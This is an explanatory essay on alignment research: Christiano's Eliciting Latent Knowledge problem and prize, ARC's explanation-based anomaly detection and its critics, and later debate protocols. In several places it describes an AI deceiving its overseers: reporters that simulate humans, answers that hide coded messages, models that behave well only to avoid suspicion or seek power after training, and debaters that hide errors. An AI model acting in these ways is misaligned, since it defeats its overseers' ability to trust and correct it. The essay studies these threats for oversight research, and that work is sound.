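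The time penalty seemed more promising than the others, because a clever set of questions might make simulating people very slow. Christiano and colleagues also suggested checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many situations, the same principle as cross-examination in debate. A dishonest reporter cannot predict which of its answers the developers will compare, so it may need a lot of computation to keep them consistent. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that there would always be some way to cheat, and that a dishonest reporter might find it with little computation.

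Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### What a solution would and wouldn't cover

A direct translator would get around some obfuscated arguments. If the model's latent knowledge includes that the conclusion is false, people can ask about the conclusion and ignore the argument. The translator would not help with questions that the model could answer only by constructing a long argument.

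A direct translator would also provide part of the informed oversight that Christiano's plan for amplification required, but only for clear questions about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues did not require the model to report what it was trying to do or whether it was lying. They also left aside the definition of corrigibility and the complexity of human values, so ELK doesn't answer Armstrong's argument that the first depends on the second.

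Christiano and colleagues thought that narrow answers might still be enough to direct a powerful AI. A person would judge only what happens to them over the next day and which future version of themselves they would trust to decide next. Each future self would do the same, until someone much wiser could judge the long-term results. A small mistake at each step could lead this chain far off course, a weakness critics had also found in amplification. Christiano and colleagues accepted the risk because people already take it. People's daily choices affect who they become, and they have to hope that their future selves will judge well.

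Even a good reward based on honest answers might not produce a safe AI, because the AI could behave well in training and seek power later. Christiano and colleagues hoped that methods for finding an honest reporter would help here too, since both problems require choosing between models that score equally well. Their larger plan still used amplification to help people judge outcomes, so it needed an answer to the objection that well-meaning workers can form a harmful organisation.

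### The ELK prize

In 2018, Christiano had paid people to object to his approach. In early 2022, *Prizes for ELK proposals* instead offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any training strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had published. An entry could win without solving ELK, as long as ARC had to think of a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC encouraged basic questions because the contest was partly meant to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute.

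*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC first evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The contest eventually drew 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. No prize reached the $50,000 ARC had offered for a promising idea that it had not considered or could not break without a new idea.

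In *ELK prize results*, ARC said that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how similar the entries would be.

Some winners, including Barnes and Nate Thomas, revived the reasoning behind iterated amplification by proposing to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Direct translation might be the easiest way to answer questions about a very simple predictor. Each later reporter would then need only a small update to keep translating directly, whereas becoming a human simulator would require a larger change.

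ARC imagined a predictor that starts to use a second, fundamentally different model of the world, at first giving it little weight. The direct translator would then need a new set of translation rules for that model, and adding a human simulator for the new part might be easier. Christiano had also counted on small gaps between rounds of amplification, but this counterexample shows that a small improvement in performance can greatly change what the overseer has to understand.

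The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter for giving answers that help another AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A direct translator should be more helpful than a human simulator because it passes on more of what the predictor knows. But a dishonest reporter could send the same information in code. It might use different phrasings as signals, or hide a message in its answers about something people cannot check, such as events on the dark side of the Moon.

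ARC acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and changing its standards slightly during the contest. It also decided itself which counterexamples were plausible. The results are therefore good evidence that all these ideas can fail in worlds people can imagine, but little evidence of how often they would fail with real models.

### From reporters to explanations

ARC's next approach to ELK was to find out why a model predicts that the camera will show a diamond, then check whether the usual reason applies to a new plan. In 2022, ARC released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on an open problem it considered central to this work. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which give good reasons to believe a mathematical statement without proving it. These arguments often start by assuming that two things are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

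For example, mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do, but nobody has proved it. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the two numbers in each pair were independent, both would be prime about once in 190 pairs. This proportion falls so slowly for larger numbers that the expected number of prime pairs grows without limit. A more careful argument adjusts for how the two numbers are related, such as both being odd or both even.

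ARC wanted to use arguments like this to explain neural networks. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, it divided the plan into three steps:

1. Define heuristic arguments precisely enough to use them as explanations.
2. Find sufficiently specific explanations for a model's important behaviours.
3. Check whether a new instance of a behaviour happens for the reason given in the explanation.

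ARC expected to make significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. It had no simple reason to think the second step was feasible and called it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses such explanations to catch unusual behaviour. In ordinary training cases, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If a new plan works by hacking the camera, that explanation no longer accounts for the video, and the system raises an alarm. Nobody has to understand the explanation or translate it into human concepts. However, one commenter pointed out that if a model already reasons deceptively during training, the normal explanation may come to include its deception.

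ARC also hoped to use explanations to estimate the probability of a disaster too rare to appear in testing. Christiano had left such rare failures to other methods when he proposed learning the prior.

### Criticism from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked on this theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. By the time he left, he had become very sceptical of the plan, and he explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

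His greatest worry was that some facts have no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words usually appeared together in its training data. ARC's method would have to treat this as a brute fact. But if it could also treat "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, it would fail to detect a model that behaved well only to avoid suspicion.

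The method could need too much compute if it required deeper explanations. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation might then use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it found any deception. Matolcsi thought ARC had no way to decide what to explain first.

Some explanations also refer to goals. People who know nothing about a supermarket's suppliers still expect to find food there, because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves. Similarly, someone could explain the vault's video by saying that a competent AI has the goal of making the camera show a diamond. But this is true whether the AI protects the diamond or hacks the camera, so the explanation can't separate the two cases, which ELK was meant to tell apart.

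Matolcsi reported that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. His own estimate was much lower, though he thought the work had a decent chance of producing some useful technique. He also said he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking, so some of his objections may not apply to the plan as they saw it.

Another researcher at ARC agreed that any realistic use of the method would have to handle facts learned from data, and had come to think this was worth working on alongside heuristic arguments. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had become much more concrete. ARC now aimed to explain everything a model computes, and to accept facts without explanation only when they were about outside data. For example, ARC should be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning,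 more accurately than by playing many games. A network with a trillion parameters would need an explanation of roughly the same size.

This makes the agenda more ambitious and easier to prove wrong. It does not yet answer Matolcsi's main objection, because ARC planned to wait until it could explain networks in purely computational settings before testing its treatment of outside data. The researcher who had returned also said ARC could not guarantee the safety of further AI systems built by an aligned AI. Unlike the induction behind iterated amplification, ARC's plan leaves that problem to whoever builds the next system.

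### Finding secrets in language models

Other researchers have studied ELK in language models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one such project, motivated by the problem that asking a model what it thinks may not reveal what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) presents ELK as an approach to scalable oversight alongside amplification and debate. Its "quirky" models are trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts, so researchers can look for the right answer in a model's internal activity when its output is wrong.

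Cywiński and Ryd (2025) studied a language model that gives hints about a secret word without revealing it. They looked for the word inside the model with two tools. The logit lens treats an intermediate stage of the model's calculation as if it were the final one and shows which words would be likely to come next. A sparse autoencoder separates the model's activity into features, many of which people can recognise. In their illustration, the secret word is "dance" and the model hints at something people do with their bodies, often rhythmically. The logit lens gives "dance" a high probability, and a feature associated with dancing is highly active.

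This resembles the simplest case Christiano and colleagues considered, in which one neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room and people can read the answer from it. They thought the hard cases would be those where a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated pattern in the model. The structure researchers hoped to find in the model could then come from the reporter instead. A secret consisting of one familiar word does not test this, because researchers already know what they are looking for and can check whether they have found it.

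## Did the objections cause the change of direction?

By the end of 2021, Christiano had heard years of objections to amplification and debate, and he was working on something else. His direction had changed in several ways, at different times. He stopped expecting amplification to work without major additions, and he proposed one, learning the prior. He left OpenAI to work on theory, and he adopted a rule that one plausible failure story is enough to reject an algorithm. His departure and his doubts about amplification may have had different causes, so the order of events doesn't establish that the objections changed his mind.

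There are four obvious explanations, and each would leave different evidence behind.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|
| Outside critics | Objections that were new to Christiano, followed by changes to the parts they attacked |
| Experiments at OpenAI and Ought | Confidence before the results and doubt after them |
| Christiano's own theoretical work | Doubts that he recorded before the critics or experiments could have prompted them |
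| Personal or institutional reasons | Changes that coincide with a new job or the loss of colleagues, whatever the state of the research |

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same change. For instance, a critic might have supplied an example whose importance Christiano worked out only years later.

### What Christiano told Shah

In March 2021, Rohin Shah asked in the comments on *My research methodology* what had made an old objection strong enough for Christiano to start working on a different algorithm. Shah recalled early objections that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them, or to reproduce brilliant flashes of insight. He thought he had read the translation example in a comment from about 2016, but he could not find it. In his view, Christiano's 2020 argument about inaccessible information mostly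 restated such objections more clearly and generally.

Christiano said he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was returning to it for a variety of reasons. He said the story was "definitely not" that he had come to believe the algorithms weren't ready. He had nearly always been able to describe a way that amplification might fail. The one possible exception was while he was writing a post about ALBA, an early version of the scheme, and he had basically found a failure for that too by the time he finished.

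If Christiano never thought the algorithms were ready, their unreadiness explains why he still had theoretical work to do, but not why he returned to it in 2021 rather than 2018.

But his confidence had fallen. By his own slightly simplified account, until mid-2017 he thought something like iterated amplification could plausibly work without too many big changes. He gave Shah several reasons for his earlier optimism and for why it changed.

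The earliest discussion of translation he remembered was at a workshop in about 2016. He thought then that the learning might happen inside the tree of questions, with the assistants working through the data together. The main open question was whether the system would stay aligned while it learned this way, and he did consider this a big problem. Around the same time, he began to think that amplification might at best provide an "enlightened prior", a well-considered judgement of what is plausible, which the system would then update as it saw evidence.

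He also had only a vague idea of what an AI would need to be safe in the worst case. He knew he wanted informed oversight, but he had not worked out which parts of it were hard or necessary. To find out, he went through many examples. One was implicit extortion, in which an attacker never makes a threat but keeps punishing an AI until it learns to comply. By early 2018, he thought amplification needed more fundamental extra ingredients, and he began discussing them with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Irving.

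This account fits the theoretical explanation best. The "enlightened prior" of about 2016 looks like an ancestor of learning the prior, which Christiano did not publish until July 2020. He told Shah that the proposal, which Barnes had renamed imitative generalization, significantly simplified a kind of algorithm he had been considering for a while.

Critics may still have contributed. Christiano did not say who brought up translation at the workshop, and the example may well have started him thinking, but he did not treat it as decisive. Even in 2021, he didn't think it was very obvious that learning inside the tree could not work, or that anyone had written up very clean arguments against it. He had been persuaded by a more specific difficulty, that a model can neither memorise nor recalculate all the intermediate results of its own training. This difficulty is only implicit in the translation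 example.

In June 2020, Christiano wrote that his post on inaccessible information did not reflect any growing pessimism about iterated amplification. A month later, he published learning the prior. Wei Dai, puzzled by the timing, asked whether Christiano had been counting the new method as a kind of amplification when he wrote the June post. Christiano answered that the June post was about the same hard cases as his work on universality a year and a half earlier, and that he had meant it to clarify his views, not to announce a change in them. He told Shah that his recent posts were largely an attempt to bring his public writing up to date with what he already thought.

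### Leaving OpenAI

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and left four years later to set up ARC, according to TIME. Filan, who interviewed him in December 2021, said Christiano had eventually run OpenAI's language-model alignment team. Christiano told Shah that he had moved into applied work in 2016, the year before he joined OpenAI, and that this was a large part of why his views stopped changing so rapidly.

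In *AMA*, an online question session that began on 30 April 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. He had generally expected to return to them eventually, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place for that work. He said he would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the alignment team.

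Other people's departures also influenced his decision to leave. Many of the colleagues he used to talk to had gone, so he gained less by staying and more by talking to people elsewhere. The departures had also led OpenAI to reorganise its safety work, which made it feel like an unusually good time to change who managed his team. He added that "this might have been a rationalization, hard to say".

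Christiano had partly achieved what he went to OpenAI to do. He wanted AI companies to have strong teams that applied the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models, because he thought people might fail simply by doing a poor job under pressure. His team continued under Jan Leike, and OpenAI now had some similar efforts. He still recommended OpenAI to people excited about this kind of work.

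These reasons explain the timing of his departure better than any objection does. He waited until somebody else could manage the team, which no critic's argument required. He told Shah that he knew plenty of people who thought that moving into applied work in 2016 had been unreasonable and that moving back now would be equally unreasonable, so he was not following their advice either time.

He had not given up on practical research either. In *My research methodology*, he wrote that there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. In the question session, somebody asked for examples of safety research that had reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe. Christiano answered by supposing that rapid, unexpected progress had pushed AI to dangerous levels, and considering which techniques developers would use. He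 expected them to train on human feedback using the best evaluations they could find. He thought the existing discussion of debate and iterated amplification would help them moderately in using AI systems for those evaluations. That role is modest compared with the hopes of 2018, but it suggests he still saw some value in both methods.

His job may also have affected how quickly his research changed. He told Shah that if he had stayed in applied work, they might have had a similar conversation some time later about another algorithm, and that the wait would probably be much shorter now that he was focused on theory. He decided in early 2018 that amplification needed something more, and published learning the prior about two and a half years later. The ELK report appeared nine months after his conversation with Shah. This fits what he expected, but the comparison is rough because he wrote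 the ELK report with two other people, and it described a problem and a series of failed solutions, not a finished algorithm.

None of this explains what he chose to work on, since a theorist with more free time could have tried to repair amplification or left it for a different problem altogether. The content of the objections matters more for explaining that choice.

### The prize for criticism

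The best place to look for any influence outside critics had on Christiano's direction is the contest he set up to attract them. In March 2018, *Prize for probable problems* offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach was doomed. Entrants had until 20 April to post a link to an argument, a paper or code, and they could submit work they had already published. Christiano planned to choose one to three favourites, perhaps with other people's help, and did not promise that his choices would be defensible.

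He warned that the contest was not meant to be fair. Because he had not explained his ideas clearly, it might be hard to say what was wrong with them even if they were hopeless. He therefore didn't want anyone to treat a lack of winning criticisms as a sign that the approach was promising.

Christiano already knew of many problems, so naming one was not enough. He most wanted entrants to consider plausible solutions to a problem and show that the natural ones failed. He later did the same with his own proposals, looking for stories of how they could fail, and ARC turned the process into a game between a builder and a breaker.

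He awarded three prizes:

- $5,000 to Wei Dai, for a post and the surrounding discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces.
- $3,000 to eric_langlois, for the argument that security amplification was probably harder than people might think.
- $2,000 to William Saunders, for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme. Christiano classified this as a clarification and not a new observation.

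All three prizewinning criticisms concern the drawbacks of showing each worker only a small piece of a task. Christiano later looked for a different algorithm because of an objection about knowledge that a model absorbs from data. Dai's translation example connects the two concerns, since a translator's skill comes from experience. Apart from that example, the criticisms were not closely related to the problem that Christiano made central in 2020.

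Christiano said the contest had helped him clarify his own thinking and see where he could make his research easier to engage with. He did not say that any entry had made him give up part of the approach. MIRI published Yudkowsky's critique in May, after the contest had closed.

The announcement may be better evidence than the results. Before anyone had entered, Christiano listed obstacles he thought might make the approach fail. One was that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to divide up safely. Another was how to build a model of the world that was competitive with an unsafe AI's and also let an amplified human detect incorrigible behaviour. He thought a closer look might show that amplification did not avoid the fundamental problems that interested MIRI. ELK, which he published more than three years later, is about a very similar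 difficulty.

The announcement also contains an early form of Christiano's worst-case standard. He hoped for a solution that "knowably works under extremely pessimistic assumptions", so he was happy to accept arguments that relied on strange situations or adversaries. He cannot have learned that standard from the contest, because it was already in the announcement. MIRI's influence is harder to rule out, because he described one of the possible obstacles in terms of MIRI's work.

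The contest was separate from the AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded alignment research in general. The prize's first round, at the end of 2017, drew more than 40 entries, according to Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *Announcement*. They had planned to give away $5,000 but gave $15,000 to six winners. Christiano also funded the fourth round, held in the second half of 2018. Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* for that round lists only ten entries and four prizes totaling $20,000, including $2,500 to Dai.

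These connections make it hard to say who counted as an outside critic. Dai won money in two contests that Christiano paid for. Saunders won a prize for making the approach look less promising, then later helped produce the internal evidence by building the web interface for OpenAI's debate experiments.

### Arguments that had already changed the plan

During the contest, a commenter asked Christiano for examples of arguments that had changed his approach. He gave three in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, and they are the clearest evidence that outsiders influenced him.

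One was an earlier comment by the same person about security amplification. It had ruled out some of Christiano's lines of argument and forced him to lower his overall goals. He thought the scheme survived in a slightly different form, but felt the point was simple enough that he should have seen it in advance.

Another concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of making predictions that considers every possible program and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of those programs might be harmful, and one proposed fix was to weight cases by their importance. A post had argued that the whole method would fail if the weights were even slightly wrong. This left Christiano very sceptical of the proposal, and more sceptical of direct attempts to make such predictions safe.

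The last example was the ensemble of predictors, a specific part of Christiano's plan. MIRI researchers argued that it would need too many models, and Christiano accepted their argument and moved to other techniques. This case has all the evidence needed to support the explanation that outside critics caused the change.

He observed that none of these arguments used heavy mathematical machinery. He was evidently willing to change his plans because of a short, informal argument and to publicly credit whoever made it, so it is more significant that he named no outside critic when he told Shah why he had decided that amplification needed extra ingredients. But he was writing a quick reply in a comment thread and could easily have left people out.

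### What the experiments changed

The experiments at OpenAI had their clearest effect on debate. Watching dishonest debaters hide errors led Barnes and Christiano to give up the hope that a short debate could show that an enormous argument was sound. It also led them to turn to the question of when people can trust what a model has learned from data, which they thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably answer better than experiments with people.

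Christiano later told Shah that the problem should have been obvious in advance, but that too many parts of the plan might be broken for him to give each one the attention it deserved. If so, he could have found the problem without the experiments, but they showed him which of his many worries deserved attention first.

The debate experiments came too late to be the original reason for Christiano's doubts about amplification. He dated those doubts to early 2018, and the experiments began in the second half of 2019. He also published his proposal for learning the prior five months before the report on obfuscated arguments. The team may have known about obfuscated arguments well before it published the report, so the experiments could have made learning the prior seem more urgent. But in his reply to Shah, Christiano gave the problem of intermediate results first and presented the debate problem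 as an additional difficulty.

A commenter on *Debate update* asked whether obfuscated arguments, or their equivalent in amplification, were the main reason that interest in amplification seemed to have declined so much over three years. These problems may have been the main reason for some researchers, but the dates Christiano gives suggest that they reinforced a decision he had already made.

Ought's experiments seem to have had even less effect. Its group sessions began in the autumn of 2018, again after Christiano had decided that amplification needed something more. He would have known about the results, since he helped fund Ought and sat on its board. But he did not mention them to Shah, and they were too inconclusive to give him a strong reason to change course. In 2018 he had wanted experiments to settle how far people could divide up intellectual work. That question was still open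 in 2021, but his next steps no longer depended on the answer.

### When people raised, accepted and acted on each objection

A reader who looks only at publication dates can easily get the causes wrong, because someone might state an objection years before Christiano accepts it, and he might accept it years before he publishes an alternative.

| Objection | Early statement | Christiano's response | Visible change |
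|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification loses a translator's skill | Workshop discussion, about 2016; Dai, 2018 | At first he hoped that learning could happen inside the tree. By early 2018 he wanted extra ingredients | Learning the prior, July 2020 |
| An ensemble of predictors needs too many models | MIRI researchers, by spring 2018 | He accepted the argument by spring 2018 | He gave up ensembles and put more hope in verification and transparency |
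| Well-meaning workers can form a harmful system | Yudkowsky, March 2018 | In May 2018 he agreed that this could happen, but said he had never assumed otherwise | None that he attributed to it |
| Workers who see only fragments can still run an attacker's program | eric_langlois, spring 2018 | He awarded it $3,000 | None that he reported |
| A model may know things that its overseer cannot find out | Christiano's own list of obstacles, March 2018 | He developed it in 2019 and explained it more plainly in June 2020 | Learning the prior, July 2020; ELK, December 2021 |
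| A liar can hide an error that neither debater can find | Irving and others, years before 2020 | He accepted in December 2020 that it was a serious limit | Less hope for debate with very long arguments, and a preference for theory or machine-learning experiments |

The translation objection took about two years to change Christiano's view, and an alternative was published more than two years after that. The first delay was partly because he had a possible answer and did not yet see why it would fail. He attributes much of the rest to applied work. Read alone, the posts of June and July 2020 might suggest that he discovered the problem and solved it within a month.

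Yudkowsky's influence is harder to determine. He dated his critique 16 March 2018, and "early 2018" could fall on either side of that date. Even an exact date might not help, because the two men had discussed these questions before Yudkowsky wrote anything down. The visible changes after his critique do not closely match its main arguments. Christiano did not abandon the idea of building an aligned system from aligned parts, and ARC's larger plan still used amplification in 2021. But Christiano's next project took up a problem that Yudkowsky had described, as the ELK report acknowledged. Yudkowsky may therefore have influenced his choice of problem without persuading him that the approach was hopeless.

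Critics do not appear to have persuaded Christiano of their overall view, since that would also have made him more pessimistic about finding a good algorithm on paper. In April 2021 he called the chance of finding one his biggest disagreement with the people around him. He put it at about 50%, while they typically thought it didn't sound likely but were excited for him to try.

### How far to trust his account

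Most of the evidence about Christiano's reasons comes from Christiano himself. In 2021 he was recalling what he had thought three to five years earlier, and people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. He was also starting an organisation whose first employees would probably do the same kind of theoretical work he did, so he had some reason to describe the move as a return to work he had always planned rather than a retreat from methods that had failed.

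Some of what he said was unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. He admitted that he should have foreseen the problem with debate, and that his reason for thinking it was a good time to leave might have been a rationalisation. More importantly, parts of his account match what he wrote at the time. His March 2018 list of obstacles shows that he already had serious doubts about what amplification could learn, and his work on universality shows that he was studying the problem of hidden knowledge well before the 2020 posts. But nothing he published at the time shows which month he decided that amplification needed extra ingredients, or what persuaded him.

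His description of his own mistakes also fits the theoretical explanation. In April 2021 he said the most important one was dismissing imitation learning between 2012 and 2014, when he basically gave up on machine-learning approaches. He recognised the mistake only when he tried to write down more carefully why he thought those approaches were doomed. Asked what had changed his mind in the previous few months, he mentioned many detailed points of theory. The most interesting was that models that tell people what they want to hear, later the central difficulty in ELK, made up a larger share of the long-term problem than he had imagined.

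The order of events alone cannot show whether the objections caused the change of direction. If amplification really cannot pass on what a model learns from data, critics, experimenters and Christiano would all probably find that limit eventually. Their doubts would appear one after another even if none of them had learned from the others. Dated notes from the 2016 workshop, or from Christiano's conversations with Irving in 2018, would be better evidence than any later recollection.

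If the objection had been enough to make a researcher change direction, Irving should have been among the first to do so, because he had helped to raise the problem with debate years before the report on obfuscated arguments. But he was still discussing how to prepare for debate in a July 2022 interview. Christiano told Shah that Irving was never as worried about such issues as Christiano was, partly because Irving wanted a method that was good enough to work in practice.

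Other people who knew about the objection also continued the research. OpenAI published its work on summarising books after Christiano had left. Anthropic reported progress on debate in 2023, other researchers proposed a new debate protocol in 2025, and another team published results from training models on debate games in July 2026.

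## Has theory since solved the hidden-error problem?

Irving continued to work on debate at Google DeepMind, where he and his coauthors dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes rules under which an honest debater with ordinary resources can beat a liar with unlimited ones. This result covers arguments that debaters can write out in full. Errors that neither debater can find occur in arguments too long to write out, and later theory is mostly about those longer arguments.

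### Writing out every step

In a "doubly efficient" debate, the rules limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater should need only slightly more computation than solving the problem alone would take. The judge should need far less, and should ask people the same number of questions however long the problem is.

The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. Debaters can predict its answers because they have learned a lot about human judgement in training. Only the judge's questions to real people count towards the human effort a debate requires.

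Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with clear flaws. Someone has to decide whether each flaw is clear, so a full review might involve thousands of human judgements. The simplest version of the debate needs at most one:

1. Alice writes out every step of the review. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what an expert would say.
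2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person if necessary.

If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to at most T log T. For a million steps, the logarithm is about 20. A second version allows for people who don't always give the same answer. Alice then predicts the probability of each answer, and if Bob disputes a prediction, the judge asks the question several times. The team checked the proof of this version with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

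A liar cannot hide an error under these rules, because Bob can check each written step himself. But Alice has to write out an argument in which a person could judge every step. This requirement rules out arguments too long to write down, as does a similar remedy that a commenter proposed to Barnes and Christiano in 2020.

### Steps for people and steps for machines

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, explains why the full argument may be too long. Computer scientists generally expect one kind of computer to be able to imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so any computation should have a version that people can check. But the slowdown can still be enormous. If the human version takes the square of the number of steps, a million steps for the AI become a trillion for people. The post gives the example of a language model that has learned a quick rule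 of thumb from its training data. A version of that rule that people could check might be as long as the data.

Recursive debate lets the debaters write out the AI's short version and expand only the step in dispute. If the AI takes 1,000 steps and each one expands into 1,000 steps for people, the debaters write about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this fails against an obfuscated argument, because Bob cannot tell which of the 1,000 steps to expand.

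The post suggests letting Bob show that Alice's questions are too hard for her. In the factoring example, Bob secretly multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice where the product's factors lie. If she can't answer, she probably couldn't answer for the original number either. Bob knows the answer to his own question, which the post calls a trapdoor.

This requires Bob to make up questions that look like Alice's and that he can answer, which is not always possible. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the puzzle is to find an input that gives one fixed output, making up an example with a known solution is as hard as solving the puzzle. If the output can vary, Bob can choose an input, run the function and use the result as the target.

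A commenter asked what would stop Alice from saying she didn't know the answer to Bob's question. The reply was that someone would have to show the two questions were about equally hard, and that the team did not know how to define "equally hard" in a useful way. The team already had a different protocol with better properties.

### An opponent who only estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

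1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely each combination of them is.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. She splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

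In each round, the judge compares Bob's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. Alice gains the difference if she correctly predicted the direction of the error and loses it if not. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a person's answer.

In earlier versions of recursive debate, Bob chose which part to attack, so he had to know where the error was. Now Alice has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong, and Bob only has to be honest about how uncertain he is.

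Suppose both debaters know that a large number is the product of two primes, but Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it does not contain the factor. Neither debater knows which of these ten subclaims is false. Bob says that her main claim is certainly false and that, because exactly one subclaim is false, each is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent.

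Alice now has to find fault with one of the 90% estimates. To keep the example simple, suppose a person can check the range she picks:

| Alice says that 90% is | Nine times in ten, the range has no factor | One time in ten, it has the factor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too low | she gains 0.1 | she loses 0.9 | 0 |
| too high | she loses 0.1 | she gains 0.9 | 0 |

She gains nothing on average, whatever she says. If she knew where the factor was, she could pick that range, say that 90% was too high and gain 0.9 every time. But if Bob had similar abilities, he would know too, and would not have said 90%.

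The proof extends this to any strategy Alice might use. It uses a procedure that starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely, then corrects his estimates each time it finds a way Alice could tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that only a limited number of corrections are possible, so Bob's final strategy does not need vastly more computation than Alice's. Nobody can follow this procedure in practice, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it.

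Alice must also divide each claim into only a few subclaims, because the computation that strategy requires includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

### When honest arguments win

The theorem guarantees both soundness, meaning that false claims do not win, and completeness, meaning that true claims can win. Soundness alone is not enough, because a method that rejected every argument would be sound but useless.

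Bob's 90% estimates show why completeness is harder. Suppose the number really is prime and all ten of Alice's subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice can win very little from him in later rounds. Bob's defence against an argument with a hidden error works just as well against an honest argument of the same form.

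To prevent this, the theorem requires the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the subclaims' errors are related.

The standard example is the claim that most studies show a drug works. Suppose 66 of 99 studies favour the drug. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Even if errors always came 17 at a time, the chance of losing the majority would be at most 66/17, or about 3.9, times the chance that a given study is wrong. With a 1% doubt about each study, the doubt about the conclusion is at most about 3.9%, so ρ is about 4.

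If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, an error in one of them would be enough to overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 50. In a proof with 99 steps that must all be right, ρ is 99, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to a 99% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

If Alice's argument is stable, she wins by answering honestly and always choosing the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. If Bob lied about the main claim, he must either keep lying until a person judges the last claim or start telling the truth and contradict what he said earlier. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so what Alice wins when she catches him outweighs anything she lost before.

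With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, an honest Alice earns at least 1/4^4, or 1/256, on average. An Alice who always lies earns at most a small amount, η. Bob can reduce η by using more computation, but each halving of η makes his strategy about four times as large.

The guarantees depend on several conditions:

- An honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument, and the argument is stable. Only completeness needs these two conditions.
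- Bob's abilities are close to Alice's. One of the researchers explained in an online discussion that a much stronger or very different Alice might make arguments that Bob could not defend against.
- The person who judges the last claim gets it right.
- Training gives Bob a good response to whatever strategy Alice has settled on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

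Soundness also holds only on average over many questions, so a liar might still do well on a particular one.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is wrong given what is true of others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors.

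### Barnes's doubts

When the team announced the protocol in June 2025, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the title, which refers to "avoiding" obfuscation, a bit misleading.

She saw two reasons for hope. The problem might rarely come up, either because liars would find it hard to construct such arguments for most claims or because honest debaters would usually have a short, stable argument available. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Researchers might also find a protocol for determining whether debaters could find an error if there was one. For example, they could find an error in a short proof that a number is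 not prime, but not in a list of ranges said to contain no factors.

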